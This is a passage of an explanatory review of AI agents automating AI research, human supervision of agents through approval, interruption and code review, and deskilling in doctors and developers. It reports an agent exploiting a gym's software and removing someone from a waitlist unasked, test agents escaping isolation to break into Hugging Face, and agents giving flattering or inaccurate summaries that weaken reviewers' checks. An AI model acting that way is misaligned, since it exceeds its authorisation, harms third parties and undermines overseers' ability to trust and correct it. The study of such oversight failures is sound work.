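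The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably real, but it doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as capable. A task counts as led by Claude only when it reaches AL4. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all up to it. The word "supervises" also covers very different arrangements. On the ten-level scale from 1978, an arrangement in which the researcher approves each action is level 5, and one in which the researcher is only notified afterwards is level 7.

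### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI estimated the difficulty of each task by how long it would take a person, and used an automated classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

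This doesn't disprove the claim, since OpenAI's definition includes human direction, but it does show how much work an AI "intern" still leaves to people. An intervention might be a quick answer to a question or a correction that saved the project, and the published share doesn't separate the two. The success rates also cover only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, and those may be the more clearly defined ones.

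By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full workday to the total.

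### Whether research has sped up in proportion

The amount of work that agents do can grow much faster than research progresses. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because research has many potential bottlenecks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports, however, that some observers see the growing use of AI in AI companies as evidence that fully automated research is on its way.

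Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows why. If a share *p* of a project's time goes to one activity, and that activity becomes *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by this factor:

$$\frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/k}$$

Suppose a team spends 40% of its time writing code, and agents make that part ten times as fast. The whole project then goes about 1.6 times as fast, since 1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56. Even if writing the code took no time, the project would go only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% of the work would remain.

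Anthropic has run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, human review became the constraint. If reviewers need more time to read the extra code, the gain is smaller than the formula would give.

Some of the additional output is work that people would otherwise have skipped. In Anthropic's employee survey, such work made up 27% of the work done with Claude's help, and it included extras such as interactive charts. This work can be useful without speeding up the development of the next model. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since its records began in January 2025, but the company's computing capacity had also grown a great deal, so agents don't explain the whole increase.

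Agents may still have sped up research, and many OpenAI employees have the impression that they have done so meaningfully. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. Eight AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI said that forming a hypothesis is fast and testing it takes most of the time, so agents that are good at engineering could relieve people of the slowest part.

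After that, progress would depend more on choosing the right experiments, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did badly. The researchers add that nobody knows how much AI development requires this kind of open-ended research. A company might make rapid progress just by improving well-defined scores.

### Whether context understanding is coming last

Khuat and colleagues assumed that machines would master the technical phases of the workflow before they could understand a problem's context. The companies' reports broadly fit this assumption. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write. That small share is weaker evidence than it seems, because a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

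The technical phases are not fully automated either. The forecast was that data engineering would need no people once someone had defined the problem, but the reviewers of both agent-written papers complained about the choice of data. The frequent interventions at OpenAI suggest that people still help with execution as well as goals. Neither MLE-bench nor Kirgis and colleagues' study required an agent to keep a working model accurate for months.

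Meanwhile, agents have gained some of the understanding that was expected to come later. They can interpret a request in plain language and propose sensible first ideas. OpenAI's staff say that agents are especially good at fixing problems with the company's internal research systems, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions for researchers. This work requires knowledge of a particular workplace, but agents can find much of it in code, error logs and messages. They do this with networks that learned largely from text, without the separate store of concepts and rules that Khuat and colleagues thought a machine might need.

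Agents seem to have more trouble with standards and facts that nobody has written down. The number of datasets a convincing paper needs is not written in any manual, and the agents guessed too low. The hospital's unwritten facts concern one place and may be known only to a few of its staff. Neither test measured whether an agent would ask about them. The evidence so far supports the claim that agents write and run code better than they choose goals or recognise an inadequate result, but not the forecast's broader claim that machines complete one phase after another, with context understanding last.

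## Supervising agents through approval, interruption and review

An agent that works on a project for days makes many choices that nobody sees at the time. Human oversight means that people monitor a system and have the knowledge, time and authority to correct or stop it. People who use agents often have the authority but lack the knowledge or the time, because an agent can work faster than they can read.

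### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role each leaves to the user. It treats autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from the agent's capability. Developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and can let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. The table applies the five roles to an analyst who asks an agent why the hospital's readmissions have risen, and adds what she would need to know in each role.

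| Role | Who does the work | How she can step in | What she must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | She plans and works, and the agent helps on request | She is in charge throughout | How to do the analysis, and when a suggestion is wrong |
| Collaborator | They share the planning and divide the tasks | She edits the agent's work or takes over a task | Which tasks the agent does badly, and what it has done so far |
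| Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for her views | She comments, pauses it or requests changes | What the hospital wants, and what the agent's questions leave out |
| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before a consequential action | She agrees, refuses or supplies a password | What the action will do, and whether anyone can undo it |
| Observer | The agent does everything | She reads its log and can switch it off | What normal work looks like, well enough to spot trouble in time |

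As people move from operating a system to supervising an agent, they have less to do in each successive role, but they may still need to know as much. An operator learns about the data by working with it. An approver needs much of the same knowledge to judge a request, but has to get it from the agent's summary or earlier experience.

Feng and colleagues use a report's format to show how a consultant differs from an approver. An agent might ask a consultant what she wants from the report, whereas it might ask an approver only to confirm a format it has already chosen. At the hospital, an agent might ask a consultant whether to count patients who return in the first two weeks. It might leave those patients out without asking an approver, and check only that she is happy with a bar chart.

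An approver's control therefore depends on which choices the agent brings to her. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not reliably recognise a consequential action, and that users who have lost interest may approve whatever they are shown. The researchers propose testing an agent first with no human help, then adding help until it succeeds. This test would measure how little help an agent needs to reach a given score, but not whether its user would notice a failure.

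Commercial agents already give their users different roles. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of such products, rates the agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, between the last two levels. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet runs on its own once a user starts it.

Users may also misjudge what an agent can do. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) sorted the advertised uses of 102 commercial agents into orchestration, creation and insight. They asked 31 people to try tasks of each kind with Manus and OpenAI's Operator. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents' abilities didn't match their expectations, and the agents were poor at the self-monitoring that good collaboration requires. This mismatch makes the collaborator's role difficult, because users need to know which parts of a task the agent does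 badly to divide the work sensibly.

### What people delegate

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) uses hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions to study what people ask Comet's agent to do. Five of the six researchers worked at Perplexity. According to The Indian Express, the data run from July to October 2025, and the study counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted on another application. About 55% of these requests were for personal use, 30% for work and 16% for education.

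Most of the tasks were mundane, such as editing documents, searching for products and managing account settings. *AI Agent Adoption Study*, a summary of the paper, reports that productivity and learning made up 57% of requests and that users moved over time from media and travel towards more intellectually demanding subjects. Comet was new, so its users were early adopters, who may have been more comfortable with technology than most people. The figures also can't show which tasks people refused to delegate or how closely they watched the agent.

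Agents can go badly wrong even on mundane tasks. In August 2026, an Australian man said he had asked an agent, an OpenClaw program running on Anthropic's Claude, to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The Indian Express reports that the agent exploited weaknesses in the gym's software to make reservations weeks before bookings opened and to remove a person ahead of him from the list, although he had not authorised it to get a place by any means necessary.

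The man presumably hadn't thought to forbid removing other people, since a human assistant would have known not to. He could add that rule next time, but nobody can list every unacceptable way to book a gym class. A request for approval would have helped only if the agent had recognised that this action needed approval and described it plainly. If it had asked only to "update the waiting list", he would probably have said yes. In a much more serious case, according to METR, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a test broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

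Users may feel in control without being able to prevent such actions. According to The Indian Express, *The Wharton Blueprint for AI Agent Adoption*, co-written by the marketing professor Stefano Puntoni, describes research in which people preferred agents with moderate autonomy. Less autonomy made an agent seem less useful, and more made people feel less free. The *Blueprint* suggests letting users edit, pause, stop or reverse an agent's actions. Those controls might have let the man restore the other person's place, but only after he found out what had happened.

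### Approving and interrupting

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to examine how users' behaviour varied with experience. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

| | New users | Experienced users |
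|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving every action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the same figures more sceptically, writing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

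Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply give the agent harder tasks that need more steering.

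The experienced users may also have differed from the others from the start. Anthropic published the figures on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Someone who found the agent unreliable would probably have stopped long before that, so the rise in automatic approval partly reflects who kept using it.

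Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes counted a person as involved when nobody was. Approving each step is less practical when a task has hundreds of steps, so people may supervise agents less closely on these tasks, even though the agents have more chances to make mistakes.

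On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking can save a user from watching constantly, but only if the agent is uncertain when there is a real problem, and the gym agent apparently was not.

Requiring approval for every action doesn't guarantee careful checking either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action. Most of these actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared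 early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers had caught six of the 116 it missed, so combining both sets of decisions would have raised the total only to 943. People might do better if the software sent them just a few doubtful requests, but the experiment didn't test that.

The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and each faced only one dangerous command. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it made the automated check the default for many customers from 14 August 2026. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests tire people out and that the automated check is the better solution, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands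 and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, a far higher rate than for single actions. A plan shows what the agent is trying to do, so it is easier to judge than a single command, which may mean little out of context. Users probably reject some plans because they have changed their minds, so this figure doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

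An agent may also fail to follow a good plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. To save time, the developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An analyst at the hospital could make the same mistake by approving a plan to "exclude planned returns" and never checking which returns the agent excluded.

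### Reviewing the finished work

People can also check an agent's work after it finishes. Programmers do this with pull requests, proposed code changes that a colleague can review before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's head of technology set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year.

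The company reached the goal in the tenth month. AI tools didn't cause all of the increase, since other things at the company changed too. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among developers whose use stayed the same. By their main estimate, AI had raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact effect is uncertain.

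| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without writing anything.

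For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. By these percentages, the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Khuat and colleagues had predicted that automation would free people to do more checking. People at this company did more checking in total but checked a much smaller share of the work.

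So far, the lighter review has not visibly damaged the software. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix after an AI-written change than to submit a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but developers can undo a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault. He and colleagues also had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught mistakes that people would otherwise have found.

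This was a favourable setting for AI, with many new projects and no limits on spending on tools. Studies of open-source software have more mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when contributors were weighted more equally, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. For the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

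The people who submit AI-written code may not be the ones who know the project best. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 67.5% of the open-source pull requests people wrote with AI came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Most of these pull requests closed without an explicit review, and those from contributors with little ownership received less scrutiny than those from core members. When people wrote code alone, contributors with little ownership received more scrutiny than core members.

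When people do review AI-written code, they may spend more effort on it than on human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds when the code was AI-written. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance.

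### What one reviewer can check

A reviewer's time limits how many mistakes they can catch, even when they check carefully. Suppose the hospital's agent makes 200 decisions a day about follow-up calls, home visits and transport, and four of them are wrong. A nurse works a 480-minute day and needs five minutes to check each decision, so she can check 96. She notices 60% of the errors she sees. If she picks decisions at random, the number of errors she catches is, on average:

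$$4 \times \frac{96}{200} \times 0.6 \approx 1.15$$

The nurse catches about one of the four errors, and has to work all day without a break to do it. If the agent becomes twice as productive with the same error rate, it makes 400 decisions and eight errors. She still checks 96 decisions and catches about one error, so her own work looks as good as before, but nearly seven errors now get past her instead of three.

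Checking all 200 decisions would take 1,000 minutes, so the hospital would need more than two nurses, and they would still miss 40% of the errors. If one nurse hurried through all 200 at 2.4 minutes each, she would catch more errors than before only if she noticed at least 29% of them.

Choosing which decisions to check could help more. If software directed her to 96 decisions that included three of the four errors, she would catch 1.8 of them on average. But the hospital would also have to check a random sample of the remaining decisions, because the software that selects cases might miss the same errors as the agent. The hospital could also follow New Zealand's plan for accident claims by letting the agent book help but leaving every refusal to a person.

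The 60% is an assumption and may be too high. If the nurse caught only 13.6% of the errors she saw, the rate at which the testers caught dangerous commands, she would find about one every four days. But she would have five minutes for each decision, while the testers were approving commands in the middle of other work.

### How agents can weaken their supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of agents makes these problems worse. Their position paper combines other people's research and does not report a new experiment. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face.

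Mitchell and colleagues start with how much work agents demand of one person. While pursuing her own goal, the user must also authorise actions, follow a long plan and foresee what might go wrong. The agent produces reasoning, tool calls and results faster than she can read them, and its account of what it did may be inaccurate. Tired users then rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because, like Bainbridge and Endsley, they expect people who only watch to become less able to take over.

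Training could make this worse, because developers often use people's approval to decide which behaviour to reinforce. If tired users readily approve confident summaries that leave out the difficulties, an agent trained on their responses will produce more such summaries, and users will have even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop. They cite evidence that people prefer agreeable systems, but they don't show that the whole loop has happened with agents.

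They propose six kinds of remedy, which the table applies to the hospital.

| Kind of remedy | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Have the nurse record her own view before she sees the agent's |
| Decision design | Require approval only for important actions, and group related ones together |
| Behavioural monitoring | Plant known errors, and notice if reviews get faster as cases get harder |
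| Training and exercises | Have nurses regularly plan some discharges without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforce breaks, and rotate people between reviewing and other work |
| Role design | Choose reviewers who know the work and don't benefit from approving it |

The remedies have drawbacks. Buçinca's experiment with meals suggests that making people think before they see advice can lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. Monitoring how long nurses spend on each case is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a nurse who knows about it can leave a file open while she does something else. Remedies that don't rely on her noticing her own fatigue, such as breaks and planted errors, are probably the most dependable.

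Users may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues object that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often as part of a longer plan. That difference is real, but people may still learn to ignore most of what an agent displays and watch for a few signs of trouble.

### Whether experienced users are still supervising

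Anthropic believes many experienced users have adapted in this way. It argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and that rules requiring approval of every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic benefits commercially when customers let its agent work for longer, but its experiment with dangerous commands supports this argument.

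Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for the decisions that need it, so they don't defend constant approvals either. They differ from Anthropic on what happens once the requests stop. Anthropic takes the higher rate of interruption as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent. Mitchell and colleagues would expect many of these users to drift into watching passively and miss the rare action they should have stopped.

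The usage data fit both views. An experienced user may interrupt more because she recognises mistakes faster, or because she has become impatient with a slow agent. Anthropic's other comparison is also inconclusive. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. But users chose their own setting, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The 2.4% figure also reflects both the automated check and the user's monitoring, so the comparison can't show whether the monitoring made any difference.

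A randomised trial could test Anthropic's view of monitoring against that of Mitchell and colleagues. Researchers could assign developers to approve every action, approve only the plan, or monitor and interrupt, with the same automated check running for everyone. They would plant harmless copies of serious errors in ordinary work and follow the same people for several months. They would count how many errors each person stopped before the damage would have occurred, and how often people interrupted work that was going well. If monitoring works as Anthropic believes, experienced users who monitor should stop more of the serious errors than those who approve every action, and keep doing so. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the experienced users who monitor should stop fewer errors as the months pass, even if they interrupt just as often.

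The trial would also need to include work other than programming. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it and compare versions before releasing it. Developers can also often undo a bad change the next day, which isn't possible when a booking error leaves a frail patient at home overnight without help. Before letting its nurses monitor the agent's bookings instead of approving them, the hospital could add ten fictitious patients a month whose bookings are wrong. If a nurse finds eight of the errors in January but only three in June, she is no longer supervising the agent effectively, even if she interrupts it often.

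## Loss of skill in people who rely on machine decisions

A nurse who finds fewer planted errors as the months pass may be bored, or may have lost some of her ability to recognise a bad booking. A change of duties might cure boredom, but restoring lost ability takes practice. People who discuss the effect of AI on skill often mix up three problems that need separate tests.

| Problem | At the hospital | How to test for it |
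|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | The nurse follows a wrong score that she would have questioned on her own | Compare her decisions with and without scores during the same period |
| Deskilling | After a year with scores, she judges patients less well without them than she used to | Compare her unaided decisions before and after that year |
| Skill never acquired | A new nurse who has always had scores never learns to judge patients without them | Train some beginners with scores and others without, then test both groups unaided |

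The students in the 1999 flight experiment followed wrong advice soon after they started using the computer aid, so they can't have forgotten how to read the gauges. Bainbridge warned about the other two problems in plant operators.

### Colonoscopy at four Polish clinics

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), followed 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

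In late 2021, the clinics installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a randomised trial, it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its installation with those done without it in the three months after.

Before the installation, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

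The rate was 25.3% in examinations with the software, compared with 22.4% in those without it during the same months and 28.4% before anyone had the software. The software therefore appears beneficial only when compared with the examinations from the same months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the value of such software if the doctors in them did worse than usual whenever it was off.

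Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the clinics installed the software. The clinics used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. Patients from a waiting list may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. At the clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, the rate fell by 12.1 percentage points, and part of that fall may only reflect a rate that happened to be unusually high that autumn. The study had no comparison group of similar clinics that never installed the software, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

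Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for 28 years. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark the screen, and kept doing so on days without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using such software. The cause makes no difference to a patient with a missed adenoma, but a habit might disappear soon after a clinic removed the software, while a lost skill would require retraining.

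### Criticism and a Norwegian trial

In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". When software reliably spots growths, a doctor may pay less attention to looking for them and more to exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do next. That could be a sensible division of work when the software is in use, but it is a poor defence of the results on days without it, when only the doctor was looking for growths. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

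The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had detection software, while they used it, and after it was removed. It measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

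| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences among doctors and patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before. The apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% disappeared with this adjustment, partly because three of the seven doctors performed few examinations in the last phase.

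This result weakens the case for deskilling but does not settle it. Pedersen and colleagues counted larger polyps, so they could have missed a decline in finding very small ones. Within their margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could still have fallen to about 23%. The software also gave those doctors no measurable help, and people may have little reason to depend on an aid that does little for them. The Norwegian doctors stopped using the software completely, while the Polish ones kept switching between days with it and days without. If the Polish doctors had a problem of habit, stopping completely might have prevented it in Norway.

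### Developers learning an unfamiliar tool

Beginners who rely on machines may never acquire the skills that an experienced doctor could lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial with 52 software developers. All of them programmed in Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

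The developers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and then code that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half of them could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if they asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind the two tasks.

Developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, or roughly 50% against 65%. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the second figure as 67% in its summary, but its chart shows about 65%.) They finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging (finding out why code fails). Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more about errors because they made more of them and had to fix them alone.

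Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the developers with AI by how they had used it.

| Way of using the assistant | Developers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
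| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The seven developers who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as the average developer without AI, and were slightly faster. But the groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own methods, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. A trial that assigned people to these methods could show whether the method itself protects learning.

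The developers took the quiz immediately after half an hour of work, so it didn't measure whether the gap would last. They also received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged them to hand the coding over to the AI. Employers often set the same conditions. Because Anthropic sells a programming assistant, it had no commercial reason to want this result, which makes the result more credible.

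### When people learned despite the help

AI assistance doesn't always leave people less able. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order from five clues. Everyone worked without help at the start and end. In between, one group continued alone, and two groups could use a small part of their bonus to buy hints that each revealed the correct position of one object. Wu and colleagues randomly assigned the people who could buy hints to a higher or lower price.

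In the final puzzles, the three groups were equally accurate, but people who had been able to buy cheap hints were slower. They took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who never had hints and 87 for those who had paid more. The cheap hints therefore seem to have reduced fluency but not accuracy. The experiment is only a weak test of heavy use, because about 40% of the people who could buy hints never did.

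People who worked longer on a puzzle before asking for a hint improved more. Persistent people may simply learn faster, so this doesn't prove that making people wait for hints would help. The number of hints didn't predict improvement once Wu and colleagues controlled for initial ability and independent effort. People who bought hints did worse afterwards than their performance with hints had predicted, so a manager who sees only assisted work may overestimate what an employee can do alone.

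One study found a gain in skill among beginners who trained with machine help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who learned colonoscopy with detection software and three who learned without it. In each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without the software, those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. The software-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer on the inspection, and Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught them to look thoroughly.

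The difference looks precise because it is based on six thousand patients, but each group had only three doctors, so one gifted or careless doctor could account for much of it. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to their training. Still, the result is plausible because the software left the trainees so much to do, whereas Shen and Tamkin's assistant could do the whole task while the developer watched. The trainees steered the camera, searched the bowel and judged every mark themselves, and they could immediately examine whatever each mark pointed to.

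### Competence and values

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) define a person's autonomy as the ability to decide and act according to values that are significantly their own, which requires competence and authentically formed values. They argue that decision support can erode both within one field of work, even if the rest of the person's life stays the same.

Buijsman and colleagues argue that skilled users of a tool know when to trust it and when to inspect it. A radiologist, for example, can see that a patient has failed to hold his breath and that the scan will be useless. Most AI systems give no such sign, so users rely on a general impression of reliability. Over time, users practise less and lose confidence in their own judgement. They then overrule the system less often, even when they are right, and so get still less practice. Buijsman and colleagues cite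 research on auditors with similar experience, which found that those who had worked mainly with support software were less able to perform audit tasks.

Buijsman and colleagues argue that people can't endorse or reject a change in their values if they are unaware of it. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with help from a language model secretly set up to favour one side. Their posts shifted towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their view, and 30% when it didn't.

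A nurse's values could change in this way even if the software were unbiased. Suppose she once gave priority to patients who were frightened or alone. After two years of lists ranked by the risk of readmission, she may come to equate need with that risk. The evidence for this part of the argument is thinner, because the experiment measured only opinions about social media, which are not deep values, and did so straight after one session. Colleagues and managers also change what a nurse cares about without her noticing, but software poses a distinctive danger because it could push thousands of nurses in the same direction at once.

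Buijsman and colleagues propose four kinds of protection, including a warning when the system is likely to fail, for example because a patient is unlike those in its training data. They also want people to have tasks of their own instead of correcting the machine's work. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read the scans independently, and the clinic followed up anything either flagged. The radiologist kept practising the whole skill, and the screening found more cancers than the usual two radiologists did. Where people must share a task with AI, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without it.

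To protect people's values, Buijsman and colleagues suggest pauses that prompt reflection and systems that adapt to each user's values. At the hospital, such adaptation could mean that two patients with the same needs receive different help depending on which nurse is on duty. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the warnings, the AI-specific training and the pauses all need more testing.

### Which skills people can afford to lose

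Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer may reasonably become worse at coding alone if she produces better programs with AI, and that few people suffer from being worse at mental arithmetic because of calculators. Van de Sande and colleagues, who include Buijsman, make a similar case for doctors. They think shifting work to software becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is unavailable or wrong.

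A clinic might accept a loss of skill if its overall results improve. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which detection software raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. A clinic whose rate starts at 28.4%, rises to 36.5% with the software and falls to 22.4% without it will find adenomas in more patients than before if it uses the software in at least 43% of examinations. But if the rate with the software is only 25.3%, as it was in Poland, the clinic will do worse than before no matter how often it uses the software.

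Even a clinic that always uses the software needs doctors who can tell when it is wrong. A doctor can dismiss a false mark by looking at one spot and recognising healthy tissue. But to notice a growth the software missed, she has to search the whole bowel herself, which is the skill the software replaces. Similarly, the nurse can check a recommended home visit by reading one file, but she can find a frail patient with a low score only if she can still recognise frailty without the score.

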